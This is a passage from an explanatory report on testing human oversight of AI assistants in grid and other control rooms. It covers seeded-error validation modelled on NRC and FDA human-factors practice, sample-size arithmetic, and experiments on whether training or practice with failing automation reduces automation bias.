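Regulators of nuclear plants and medical devices already ask companies to test people and equipment together. The nuclear version, integrated system validation, tests a control room's hardware, software, procedures and staff as one system, usually on a simulator. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) described the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff now review such tests using the criteria in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara,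 Higgins and colleagues, 2012), known to engineers as NUREG-0711.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for a similar practice, called human factors validation, in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). The guidance dates from 2016. The August 2026 revision mainly updated its terms and did not fundamentally change the tests, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), by the consultancy Emergo by UL. Both practices cover equipment in general, but a developer can adapt most of their steps to AI assistants.

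### Choosing fair errors

The developer first identifies the wrong proposals that the assistant could plausibly make and that would do serious harm. The FDA has manufacturers identify "critical tasks", in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and wants the final test to include them. Deciding whether to accept an AI proposal that could cause a blackout or a death would be such a task.

The assistant's failures are a good source of realistic errors. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes an automatic controller that completed 706 of 764 scenarios without human help on a simulated grid with 186 lines. A developer could search the 58 failures for actions that looked reasonable but made matters worse, although some of those scenarios may have been impossible to save.

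Past failures will not cover everything a developer needs to test. The NRC also wants scenarios with failed sensors and degraded displays, scenarios in which staff monitor an important automatic system, and scenarios designed to provoke human error. It warns companies against favouring scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or likely to end well.

A seeded error is fair if the operator can detect it with the information and time available. Suppose the assistant proposes sending power through a line that a maintenance crew will disconnect in 20 minutes. The error is fair if the operator can open the maintenance schedule and has time to read it. If the crew changed its plans without telling the control room, no operator could catch it.

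Whether an error is a fair test depends on how much time the operator has. An error that takes five minutes to find is fair if the operator has nine minutes to decide, but unfair if they have only three. If operators would have only three minutes in real work, human oversight can't stop that error, so even if the developer drops it from the test, the assistant needs another safeguard against it.

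A developer can check whether the test is fair by giving the same cases to a separate group of experienced operators, with the same screens and time limit, and telling them to look for errors. If most of them miss an error, it is probably too hard to find. If most of them find it but operators in the main test do not, those in the main test probably did not think to look.

Fair errors can still be hard to catch. The NRC gives the example of a ruptured tube in a reactor's steam generator when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have also failed. Operators then see only slight changes in pressure and water level that could have other causes, so they have to reason from their knowledge of the plant. An AI diagnosis that blamed one of those other causes would be a hard but fair seeded error if the readings were enough to rule that cause out.

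### From prototype to full simulation

Early tests, which the FDA calls formative evaluations, use a prototype and a few operators. Participants may think aloud while they work, and the tester can interrupt to ask why they hesitated. The tester might learn, for example, that an operator mistook the time of a demand forecast for the time of the proposal. These tests help developers improve the interface, but the FDA warns against using them to estimate how often problems will occur, because participants may be unusually careful or well trained.

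The final test uses the finished interface, and participants no longer think aloud because people do not do this at work. The NRC wants the simulator to match the real control room, including its lighting, noise and the delay before data appear on screen. Test staff play the people outside the room and answer calls from a script. The scenarios should include heavy workloads, sudden bursts of activity after quiet periods and, as far as possible, conditions that cause fatigue. These details matter because operators check AI proposals less when other tasks compete for their attention.

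Participants should resemble the people who will do the job. The NRC wants licensed operators rather than engineers or trainers, and excludes people who helped with the design, took part in earlier evaluations or were chosen for their skill. The team running the test must also have had no part in the design.

Participants should also get the same training as future staff, but no practice on the test scenarios. The FDA wants a gap of an hour to a day or more between training and testing, because people forget what they learned. If participants then make errors on critical tasks and the manufacturer proposes more training as the remedy, it has to provide data showing that the extra training reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

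Before the test begins, the developer should decide what counts as a pass. Otherwise, a company whose operators catch 24 of 29 errors may be tempted to call 83% good enough. The NRC asks companies to separate pass/fail measures from diagnostic ones and to justify each threshold, for example by an engineering requirement or by comparison with an existing system. For an AI assistant, the catch rate and the false-rejection rate could be pass/fail measures. Whether the operator opened the maintenance schedule would be diagnostic, because it helps explain a miss.

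Scoring operators by how closely their actions match the AI's suggestions would penalise them for catching seeded errors. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) judged participants partly by this measure in a simulated process control room. It made sense there because the researchers had designed the experiment so that the AI's suggestions were optimal.

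### Comparing operators, AI and both together

A high catch rate does not show that the human check improves the outcome, because operators may also reject many good proposals. The developer therefore needs to compare how the operator alone, the AI alone, and the operator with the AI perform on similar cases.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes comparing the performance of human-AI pairs with that of AI alone in AI research. If the human's main role is to oversee the AI, a better result from the pair indicates that the oversight still helps. Recruiting experts and running matching tests is expensive, but adding an AI-only test costs little once the results from human experts exist.

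Operator B from the earlier invented example shows why all three results matter. Over 1,000 proposals, the AI alone would do 500 units of harm, and B's checking cut that to 226. But if B would do only 150 units of harm without the assistant, the company should not install it.

Seeding can distort this comparison by making the assistant err more often than it really does. If half of the 1,000 proposals were wrong and B's two rates stayed the same, B's check would cut the harm from 5,000 units to 1,540. If only five proposals were wrong, the same check would raise the harm from 50 units to about 95. The developer should measure the two rates in the test, then calculate the harm using the assistant's actual error rate. This calculation assumes that operators are equally alert however often the assistant errs, which is doubtful.

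### How many seeded errors are enough?

If operators catch all 29 errors in a test, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of errors. Operators who miss 10% have a 90% chance of catching any one error, an 81% chance of catching two in a row and about a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row. With a higher miss rate, a perfect score would be even less likely. With only 28 errors, the chance is 5.2%, just too high for 95% confidence.

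| Claim, with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed if operators miss none | Seeded errors needed if operators miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Operators miss fewer than 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Operators miss fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Operators miss fewer than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Operators miss fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |

The smallest test is often a poor choice because good operators will probably fail it. Operators with a true miss rate of 5%, well below the 10% limit, have only a 23% chance of catching all 29 errors. To give them about an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need to seed roughly 200 errors and allow up to a dozen misses.

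The developer also cannot start with 29 errors, see one miss and then add 17 more to reach 46, because that gives the system two chances to pass. If the true miss rate is 10%, this raises the chance of passing by luck from 4.7% to about 7.2%.

All these figures assume that the errors are independent, meaning that catching or missing one does not change the chance of catching the next. Errors shown to the same operator are not independent, because some operators check more carefully than others. In an extreme case, four operators in five catch every error and the fifth accepts everything. The overall miss rate is 20%, twice the limit, but the chance of a perfect score depends heavily on how many operators the developer tests:

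| Test | Chance that operators catch every error |
|---|---|
| One operator, 29 errors | 80% |
| Ten operators, 3 errors each | 11% |
| 29 operators, 1 error each | 0.2% |

The errors have to vary as well. If all 29 operators see the same faulty forecast, the developer learns how well operators in general catch that fault, but almost nothing about how well they catch others.

An operator who has just caught two bad proposals will probably read the next one more carefully than on an ordinary shift. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses how to design experiments in which people encounter the same algorithm repeatedly.

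To keep operators from expecting errors, the developer has to surround each error with many correct proposals, so a realistic test takes longer when the assistant is more accurate. Suppose one proposal in 20 is wrong and each takes four minutes to judge. A session with a single error then lasts 80 minutes, and testing 29 operators takes about 39 hours of their time in total. If only one proposal in 100 is wrong, each session lasts nearly seven hours and the total rises to 193 hours.

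Established practices do not require numbers like these. The FDA generally recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as doctors and patients. It cites a 2003 experiment with 60 software users, in which random samples of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems. But the FDA's aim is to find and fix design faults, not to measure how often people make a particular error. If 10% of users would accept a certain wrong proposal, there is a 21% chance that none of 15 participants would.

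The NRC uses pass/fail criteria, but its tests involve crews, and few crews may be available. It prefers to give each crew a similar range of scenarios rather than assign scenarios at random, because random assignment reduces bias only when there are many crews. It also wants companies to leave a margin of error, because performance may vary more in a real plant than in the test.

### Testing again after changes

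The FDA wants manufacturers to retest a design they have changed in response to errors, partly because the change may create new problems. The NRC likewise expects companies to consider another validation when a modification could change operators' tasks or workload, though minor changes may not need one.

A model update may change which errors operators encounter, even if it looks minor because the screen stays the same. When the developers of the grid controller removed the part that plans changes to power output, the controller completed only slightly fewer scenarios, 682 instead of 706. But it failed in 43 scenarios that the full version had completed, and completed 19 in which the full version had failed. An operator who had learned where one version went wrong would have had to learn this again for the other.

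Such an update might not lead to a new test of a medical device. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) describes a flowchart that the FDA published in May 2026 to help manufacturers decide what evidence to submit. For a modified device, the first step is to check whether the interface, users, uses, surroundings, training or labels have changed. A manufacturer might argue that a new model behind the same screen changes none of these. However, the consultancy Research Collective reports that the FDA's updated definition of a user interface includes device logic as an example, which could cover the model.

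The manufacturer may not have to submit test results even if an update affects a critical task, because the FDA also considers the interface's record of use, its complexity and the existing safeguards. A good record is weak evidence if the new model makes different mistakes.

For a retest, the developer can reuse some of the old seeded errors to see whether performance has changed, and add errors typical of the new model. The retest should use different operators, because those from the first test may recognise the old errors.

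### A protocol for grids, railways and air traffic

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) reported that there was no standard way to test such an assistant. It suggested giving operators increasingly difficult tasks and measuring their performance, what they learned and how usable they found the assistant.

AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project running from October 2023 to March 2027, has written an evaluation protocol for AI in power grids, railways and air traffic control. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, describes 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. According to the report, the protocol covers technical performance, robustness and safety, and the balance between the AI and the human. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two validation campaigns.

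In the simulations, software agents imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well the AI copes and recovers. These simulations could also supply realistic seeded errors. If a simulated attack on a sensor led the assistant to propose an action that would overload a line, the researchers could show operators that proposal and see who rejected it.

The human side of the protocol includes workload, trust and user experience. Researchers assess these through InteractiveAI, an interface that shows operators the state of the network, warnings and the AI's suggestions. The results could show that the assistant is tiring or annoying to use, but a developer would still need to measure how often operators catch its errors.

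The progress report covers the period to September 2025 and gives no results with real operators. In February 2026, *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) presented the project's assistant for grid operators and a plan to bring its parts together at the French grid operator RTE that April. The project has since made the assistant open source (Enlit World, *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*), so other grid companies could test it with their own staff. The controller that completed 706 of 764 scenarios ran on a benchmark from this project, but its score is for an AI alone and does not show how operators would do on the same scenarios, with or without help.

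### What simulation cannot show

Participants who know they are in a test may be more careful than at work, but they may also assume that the organisers have checked everything. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of a user who doesn't check the expiry date on a part because they don't expect expired parts in a test. It lets manufacturers classify such a mistake as a "test artifact", but warns that many test artifacts may mean the test was too unrealistic and needs repeating. A developer could misuse this category to explain away missed errors, so the rules for excluding a miss should also be set before the test.

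Simulations also tend to leave out the pressure to keep production going. The NRC mentions the absence of conflicts between productivity and safety as a possible limitation that companies should document. An operator who rejects a cheap switching action in a real control room may have to pay a power station to change its output instead, and a supervisor may ask why, but rejecting the same action in a simulation has no such consequences.

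If operators catch all 29 seeded errors, the developer can conclude only that they catch errors like those 29. The test doesn't cover kinds of failure the developer never thought of. Scores can also miss problems. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), which describes a simulator for testing AI air traffic controllers, acknowledges that its measurements do not fully capture whether the AI's intentions are appropriate. An instruction might keep every aircraft at a safe distance but leave a human controller with an awkward situation ten minutes later. The simulator therefore also lets people take part in the evaluation.

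Finally, a test session lasts hours, whereas operators may use an assistant for years, long enough for the habit of checking to fade.

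## Does teaching operators about AI and automation bias work?

Teaching can make people question AI proposals more often, but it is less clear that it helps them tell wrong proposals from right ones. The controlled experiments had mixed results, and most used students or lay volunteers. The studies with people closest to real operators were a trial with physicians and an experiment with military cadets, but neither randomly assigned participants to be taught or untaught.

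### The comparison that would answer the question

A good test would teach a randomly chosen half of a group of similar operators. Both halves would then judge the same AI proposals, some of them wrong, and the experimenter would compare their catch rates and false-rejection rates. Random choice matters because people who sign up for a course on AI may already be more careful.

The test needs to include correct proposals as well as wrong ones, in case the course only makes operators reject more of both. Ideally the experimenter would also wait a few months before testing, since an operator may not meet a dangerous proposal until long after the course.

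Such a test needs many operators. If operators catch 50% of wrong proposals without the course and 65% with it, and each judges one wrong proposal, the experimenter needs about 170 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Showing each operator several wrong proposals reduces that number, but less than proportionally, because one person's judgments are not independent of each other.

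### Physicians who had taken a course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed 20 hours of teaching on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. A random half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

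| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the loss in reasoning score is 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the harm is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the whole loss came from the other three, where it would average about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so those who read the wrong advice may have lost more than the average.

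The trial shows that physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice after a 20-hour course, but not whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. Untaught physicians might have lost 25 points, in which case the course prevented much of the loss, or they might have lost the same 14. To find out, the researchers would have needed two more groups, both untaught, one with error-free recommendations and one with wrong ones. But their aim, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), was to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias among physicians. Their later trial of confidence lights can't show whether training helps either, because both of its groups had AI training.

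Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source may have this effect. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might do just as badly, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a person. The experiment with Greek teachers gives the objection some support, because a wrong mark misled them even when they thought a colleague had given it.

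What a course should teach depends on why physicians accept wrong diagnoses. If they defer specifically to machines, explaining how language models fail may help. If they tend to accept whatever diagnosis is already on the page, they may need practice in weighing any second opinion, including a colleague's.

A larger study of medical students also lacked a comparison group that wasn't taught about AI. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they apparently noticed that it had changed their minds but not whether it had made them more accurate. Comparing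 each student's two rankings shows how the chatbot affected accuracy, but the study has no similar comparison for the lecture.

### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from a 2022 survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only those aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

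Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0% of the time. After adjusting for several differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

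They also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, 44.4% of the time for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably overstate under-reliance. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI, so cadets had about 524 rounds with AI advice. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to cover all the rounds with AI advice, although the AI was right in only about half. If every counted case were a rejection of right advice, cadets would have rejected it almost nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

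The cadets did better with wrong advice, but it is hard to say why, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. In the practice rounds, before any advice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. Guessing would give about 50%, and someone who is nearly guessing has little reason to keep an answer when advice contradicts it. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets were also tested three years later than the public, all attended one institution in one country, and could expect to use such systems in their careers.

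The study's analysis gives little evidence that knowledge of AI made the difference. Cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, but after adjustment the index did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

The cadets showed good judgement most clearly in how they responded to a description of the adviser's testing. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it had undergone extensive testing and training, compared with 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public's rates barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Asking how well a system has been tested is sensible, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

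Kahn and colleagues write that the cadets' training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, but that they can't definitively prove it. Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests such training "could be effective", but Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as proof that training works.

The earlier survey also gives a reason to be careful with short courses. Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If individuals go through the same stages as they learn, a brief introduction might make beginners more confident without yet improving their judgement. The survey can't establish this because it compared different people instead of following the same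 people over time. Overconfidence also doesn't necessarily fade with more knowledge. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which the more AI-literate ChatGPT users overestimated their own performance more than novices did.

### Experiments that varied the teaching

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) varied the instructions people received before working with an automated aid. Teaching people about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

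A plausible reason is that a proposal on the screen reminds people of their training, while nothing appears to prompt a check when the system misses a problem. A grid operator might therefore finish such a course better at questioning a proposed switching action but no better at noticing an overloaded line that the assistant missed. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias fits the result for omission errors better than the result for commission errors. The experiment with cadets did not test omissions, because participants could revise an answer only if they had received advice.

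Some very short lessons seem to have worked. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, summarise three earlier experiments. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance with a short text warning people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text, and Bo and colleagues (2024) did the same with reminders to verify what the AI says. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, tested tutorials, again on lay people, who lack the professional knowledge that an operator could use to check a proposal.

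Puppart and Aru's own experiment was less encouraging. They randomly assigned 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools to read one of two texts. The full text explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The control group read only a general introduction. Each student then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

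Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance. Judging from the spread of the scores, the lesson's true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13. With only 36 students, the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

The lesson may also have failed to teach the most important part, ChatGPT's limitations. Students who read the full text felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations. Puppart and Aru had excluded five people who read the full text in under 30 seconds, so students who skipped the lesson can't explain the result.

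A longer course produced clearer changes in behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. In small groups, the pupils then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

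Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out important information. Workshop pupils rejected the incomplete prompts more often. When they used an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the other pupils.

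These results are promising but less secure than those of a randomised experiment. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the school timetable, so one class may have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less diligent than those who took it. Finally, the pupils judged prompts, which are instructions to an AI, whereas operators mostly judge what an AI proposes to do.

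Another experiment did assign its AI-literacy teaching at random, but it concerned persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 141 US adults play the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word in a text, imitating sample answers and choosing the responses that people would prefer. Another 133 adults watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade each participant to give to charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or book a featured hotel.

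The tutorial lowered the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. If the chatbot had persuaded half of the video group, for example, it would have persuaded about 37% of the tutorial group. The confidence interval includes effects close to zero. The experiment shows that teaching can change what people do, not just what they say about AI, but donating to a charity is not an error in the way that accepting a wrong diagnosis is.

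### Does teaching make people reject good proposals?

Teaching doesn't always increase under-reliance, which fell in the experiments by Morrill and Noetel and by Bo and colleagues. The table shows how often people rejected bad and good suggestions in two other experiments.

| | Taught | Untaught |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru: wrong solutions rejected | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Puppart and Aru: right solutions rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
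| Clerc and colleagues: incomplete prompts rejected | 48.5% | 33.3% |
| Clerc and colleagues: good prompts rejected | 25.6% | 20.8% |

The Estonian students who read the lesson rejected nearly twice as many correct solutions as the control group, a statistically significant difference. The control group rejected wrong solutions 25 percentage points more often than correct ones, compared with about 14 points for the students who read the lesson. The lesson may therefore have made students more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors.

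If a lesson changed the operator's two rates in the earlier invented example by as much as it did here, the operator would catch about four more of the 50 wrong proposals but reject about 168 more of the 950 right ones. The lesson would do more good than harm only if accepting a wrong proposal were more than about 47 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. With the changes seen among the French pupils, the threshold would be about six times. Both figures are rough, since some of the underlying differences could be due to chance.

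The French pupils' results also indicate that rejecting a good suggestion is not always harmful. When untaught pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they used it. Workshop pupils who did the same scored no lower on average. A false rejection does less harm if the person can come up with an equally good alternative, as an experienced grid operator sometimes can.

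General calls for scepticism seem less useful than specific information about when an AI is likely to fail. In two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Encouraging distrust did not improve performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the researchers' centre, TRR 318. A general warning doesn't tell people which proposals to doubt, whereas the text in Chiang and Yin's 2021 study named a situation in which the AI was likely to fail.

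This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and participants differed. Bo and colleagues reduced both kinds of error with fairly general reminders. A fair test would give one group a general warning and another a list of the system's known weaknesses, then have both judge the same proposals. For the grid assistant, the list might include storms, recent changes to the maintenance schedule and faulty sensors.

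There is weak evidence that people can become more selective. In the persuasion experiment, fewer people in the tutorial group than in the video group gave to the charity, but those who did gave more on average ($72 compared with $63). When the chatbot named no cause, people in the tutorial group who paid gave less on average than those in the video group ($43 compared with $61). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so they may reflect differences in who agreed to pay.

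### Knowledge of AI or knowledge of the job

Someone who doubts an AI's answer still has to find a better one. The Estonian students rejected wrong solutions 69 times but solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four options would have been right about 25% of the time. Most of them had good reason to doubt ChatGPT but couldn't do the maths, and a lesson about language models would not have taught them how.

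Skill at the task may therefore matter as much as knowledge of AI. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting good AI recommendations and rejecting misleading ones. The correlation was moderate (0.37), and enjoying mental effort was just as closely linked to good decisions. A correlation can't show that teaching someone to program would make them a better judge of AI advice, since able students may do well at both.

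Other evidence suggests that knowledge of AI helps. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were extremely familiar with it. But clinicians who know machine learning well may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as age and confidence. An experiment could separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of knowing the job by giving some operators a day of training on how the AI works and others a day on difficult cases from their own job, then testing both groups with the same wrong proposals.

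The usual measures may also not show employers whether people have learned what a course was meant to teach. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees in a robotics programme, some of them from the US Navy, improved significantly on quizzes at the end of each unit of an AI course, but not on two broader tests of AI literacy. One group had only 13 trainees, so the broader tests could have missed a modest improvement. Even so, an employer who saw only the quiz results would have thought the course more successful than the broader tests suggest.

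In the study by Clerc and colleagues, pupils' self-reported attitudes to AI and awareness of their own thinking also did not predict how well they used the chatbot or how good their final answers were. A company that documents its AI training with attendance records and a satisfaction survey would therefore have little evidence that its operators catch more errors.

The evidence also covers very short periods. The Estonian students and the US adults took their tests straight after the lesson, and the French pupils two days later. Someone who has just read about an AI's mistakes is likely to be looking for them, whereas an operator may have approved thousands of good proposals since the course.

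An employer that has to train everyone can still measure the effect of teaching. It could give all operators the basic course they need to do the job, then randomly choose half for an extra day on automation bias and the assistant's known failures. Six months later, all the operators would judge proposals in a simulator, some sound and some with planted errors. Comparing the two groups would show whether the extra day still made a difference. The other half would take the extra day after the test.

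## Does practice with a system that fails work?

People who have seen an automated system make errors check its output more carefully than people who have only been told that it can fail. In the largest experiment described here, about 5% of those who had already seen the system make a wrong diagnosis followed a later wrong diagnosis, compared with about 20% of those who had only been warned. But practice with one kind of failure did not protect people against another, and the experimenters did not measure whether practice made people reject correct diagnoses.

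### Why experience might teach more than a warning

An operator who hears that an assistant is "highly reliable but not perfect" still doesn't know how often checking would be useful. Experience allows a rough estimate. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of failure from a short record by adding one to the number of failures and dividing by the number of cases plus two. After ten correct proposals, an operator would put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1 in 12, or about 8%. After two failures in ten proposals, the estimate would be 3 in 12, or 25%. Another 100 correct proposals would reduce these estimates to 0.9% and 2.7%. The operator who had met failures would still have three times as much reason to check as the other, but far less than at the start.

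The pattern of failures matters as well as their number. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system missed.

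Even the systems with constant reliability missed some malfunctions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), probably an early report on the same experiment, gives more detail. The system caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions at its high setting and 9 of 16 at its low setting. Over the 100 minutes before the experimenters switched it off, it therefore missed 20 malfunctions if it stayed on high, 45 if it alternated and 70 if it stayed on low. Only people with the alternating system became good at catching the misses, detecting more than 80% of them after the first 40 minutes. People with the constantly low system did no better than people with the constantly high one, although their system had failed more than three times as often.

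The researchers argue that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first use it, and keep that idea if the device always behaves the same way. All participants knew from a warning that the system was not completely reliable, but this did not prevent them from forming a fixed idea of it. They also had little chance to learn from failures they overlooked, because a malfunction that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds without any message. This was true of the alternating system too, so it doesn't explain the difference, but it shows how someone can work alongside dozens of failures and miss most of them.

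When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently with either kind of system. However, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of studies from healthcare and other fields, found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people had to make a diagnosis and checking the machine's answer was complicated. A grid operator judging a switching action is in much the same position, even on a quiet shift.

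### Practising wrong diagnoses

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin directly tested practice with failing automation in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends what to do. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. At the same time, they must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a symbol that appears at random. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know what each person checked.

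In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an experiment with 24 participants who were trained to use a diagnostic aid. One group was only told that the aid could fail, while the other also experienced failures during training. The group that experienced failures checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always completely. The same researchers had reported a very similar comparison in 2006, possibly with the same participants, so the two reports are best treated as one piece of evidence.

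More checking did not rule out mistakes. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), five of the 24 participants (21%) followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Five errors are too few to show whether practice reduced commission errors. Assuming 12 people per group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five errors had come from the same group.

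### Does the benefit extend to other kinds of error?

A diagnostic aid can fail by giving a wrong diagnosis or by raising no alarm when there is a fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether practice with missed alarms would also help people catch wrong diagnoses. They warned all 23 participants in the analysis that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. The experimenter gave these participants feedback every 20 minutes, so they knew about both missed faults.

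The participants then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It correctly handled nine faults in a row before it missed one.

| | Practised missed alarms | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute to check the system while no alarm was active | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis at the end | About 74% | About 74% |

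Practice greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm but did not reduce commission errors. Even after two more missed alarms during the test, about three-quarters of participants followed the wrong diagnosis that came next. In the 2006 experiment, people who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully, but they did not check the system more often when the aid raised no alarm. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the operator relies on.

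The group that had received only a warning caught up at the second missed alarm, so they apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from practice. The percentages come from only about ten people per group, but they suggest that operators will learn from their first serious failure whether it happens in training or in real work, and that the benefit of training is that nobody gets hurt.

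People followed a wrong diagnosis at a rate of 21% in one experiment and 74% in the other, although both used versions of the same simulation. Neither figure predicts how often operators would do so in a real control room.

### One early failure and its effect two hours later

Manzey and colleagues later ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. All the students learned to diagnose faults without the aid. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's conference report on the same experiment, *Misuse of automation*, says that they had to pass a test of this skill before taking part. They were also told that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check its diagnoses.

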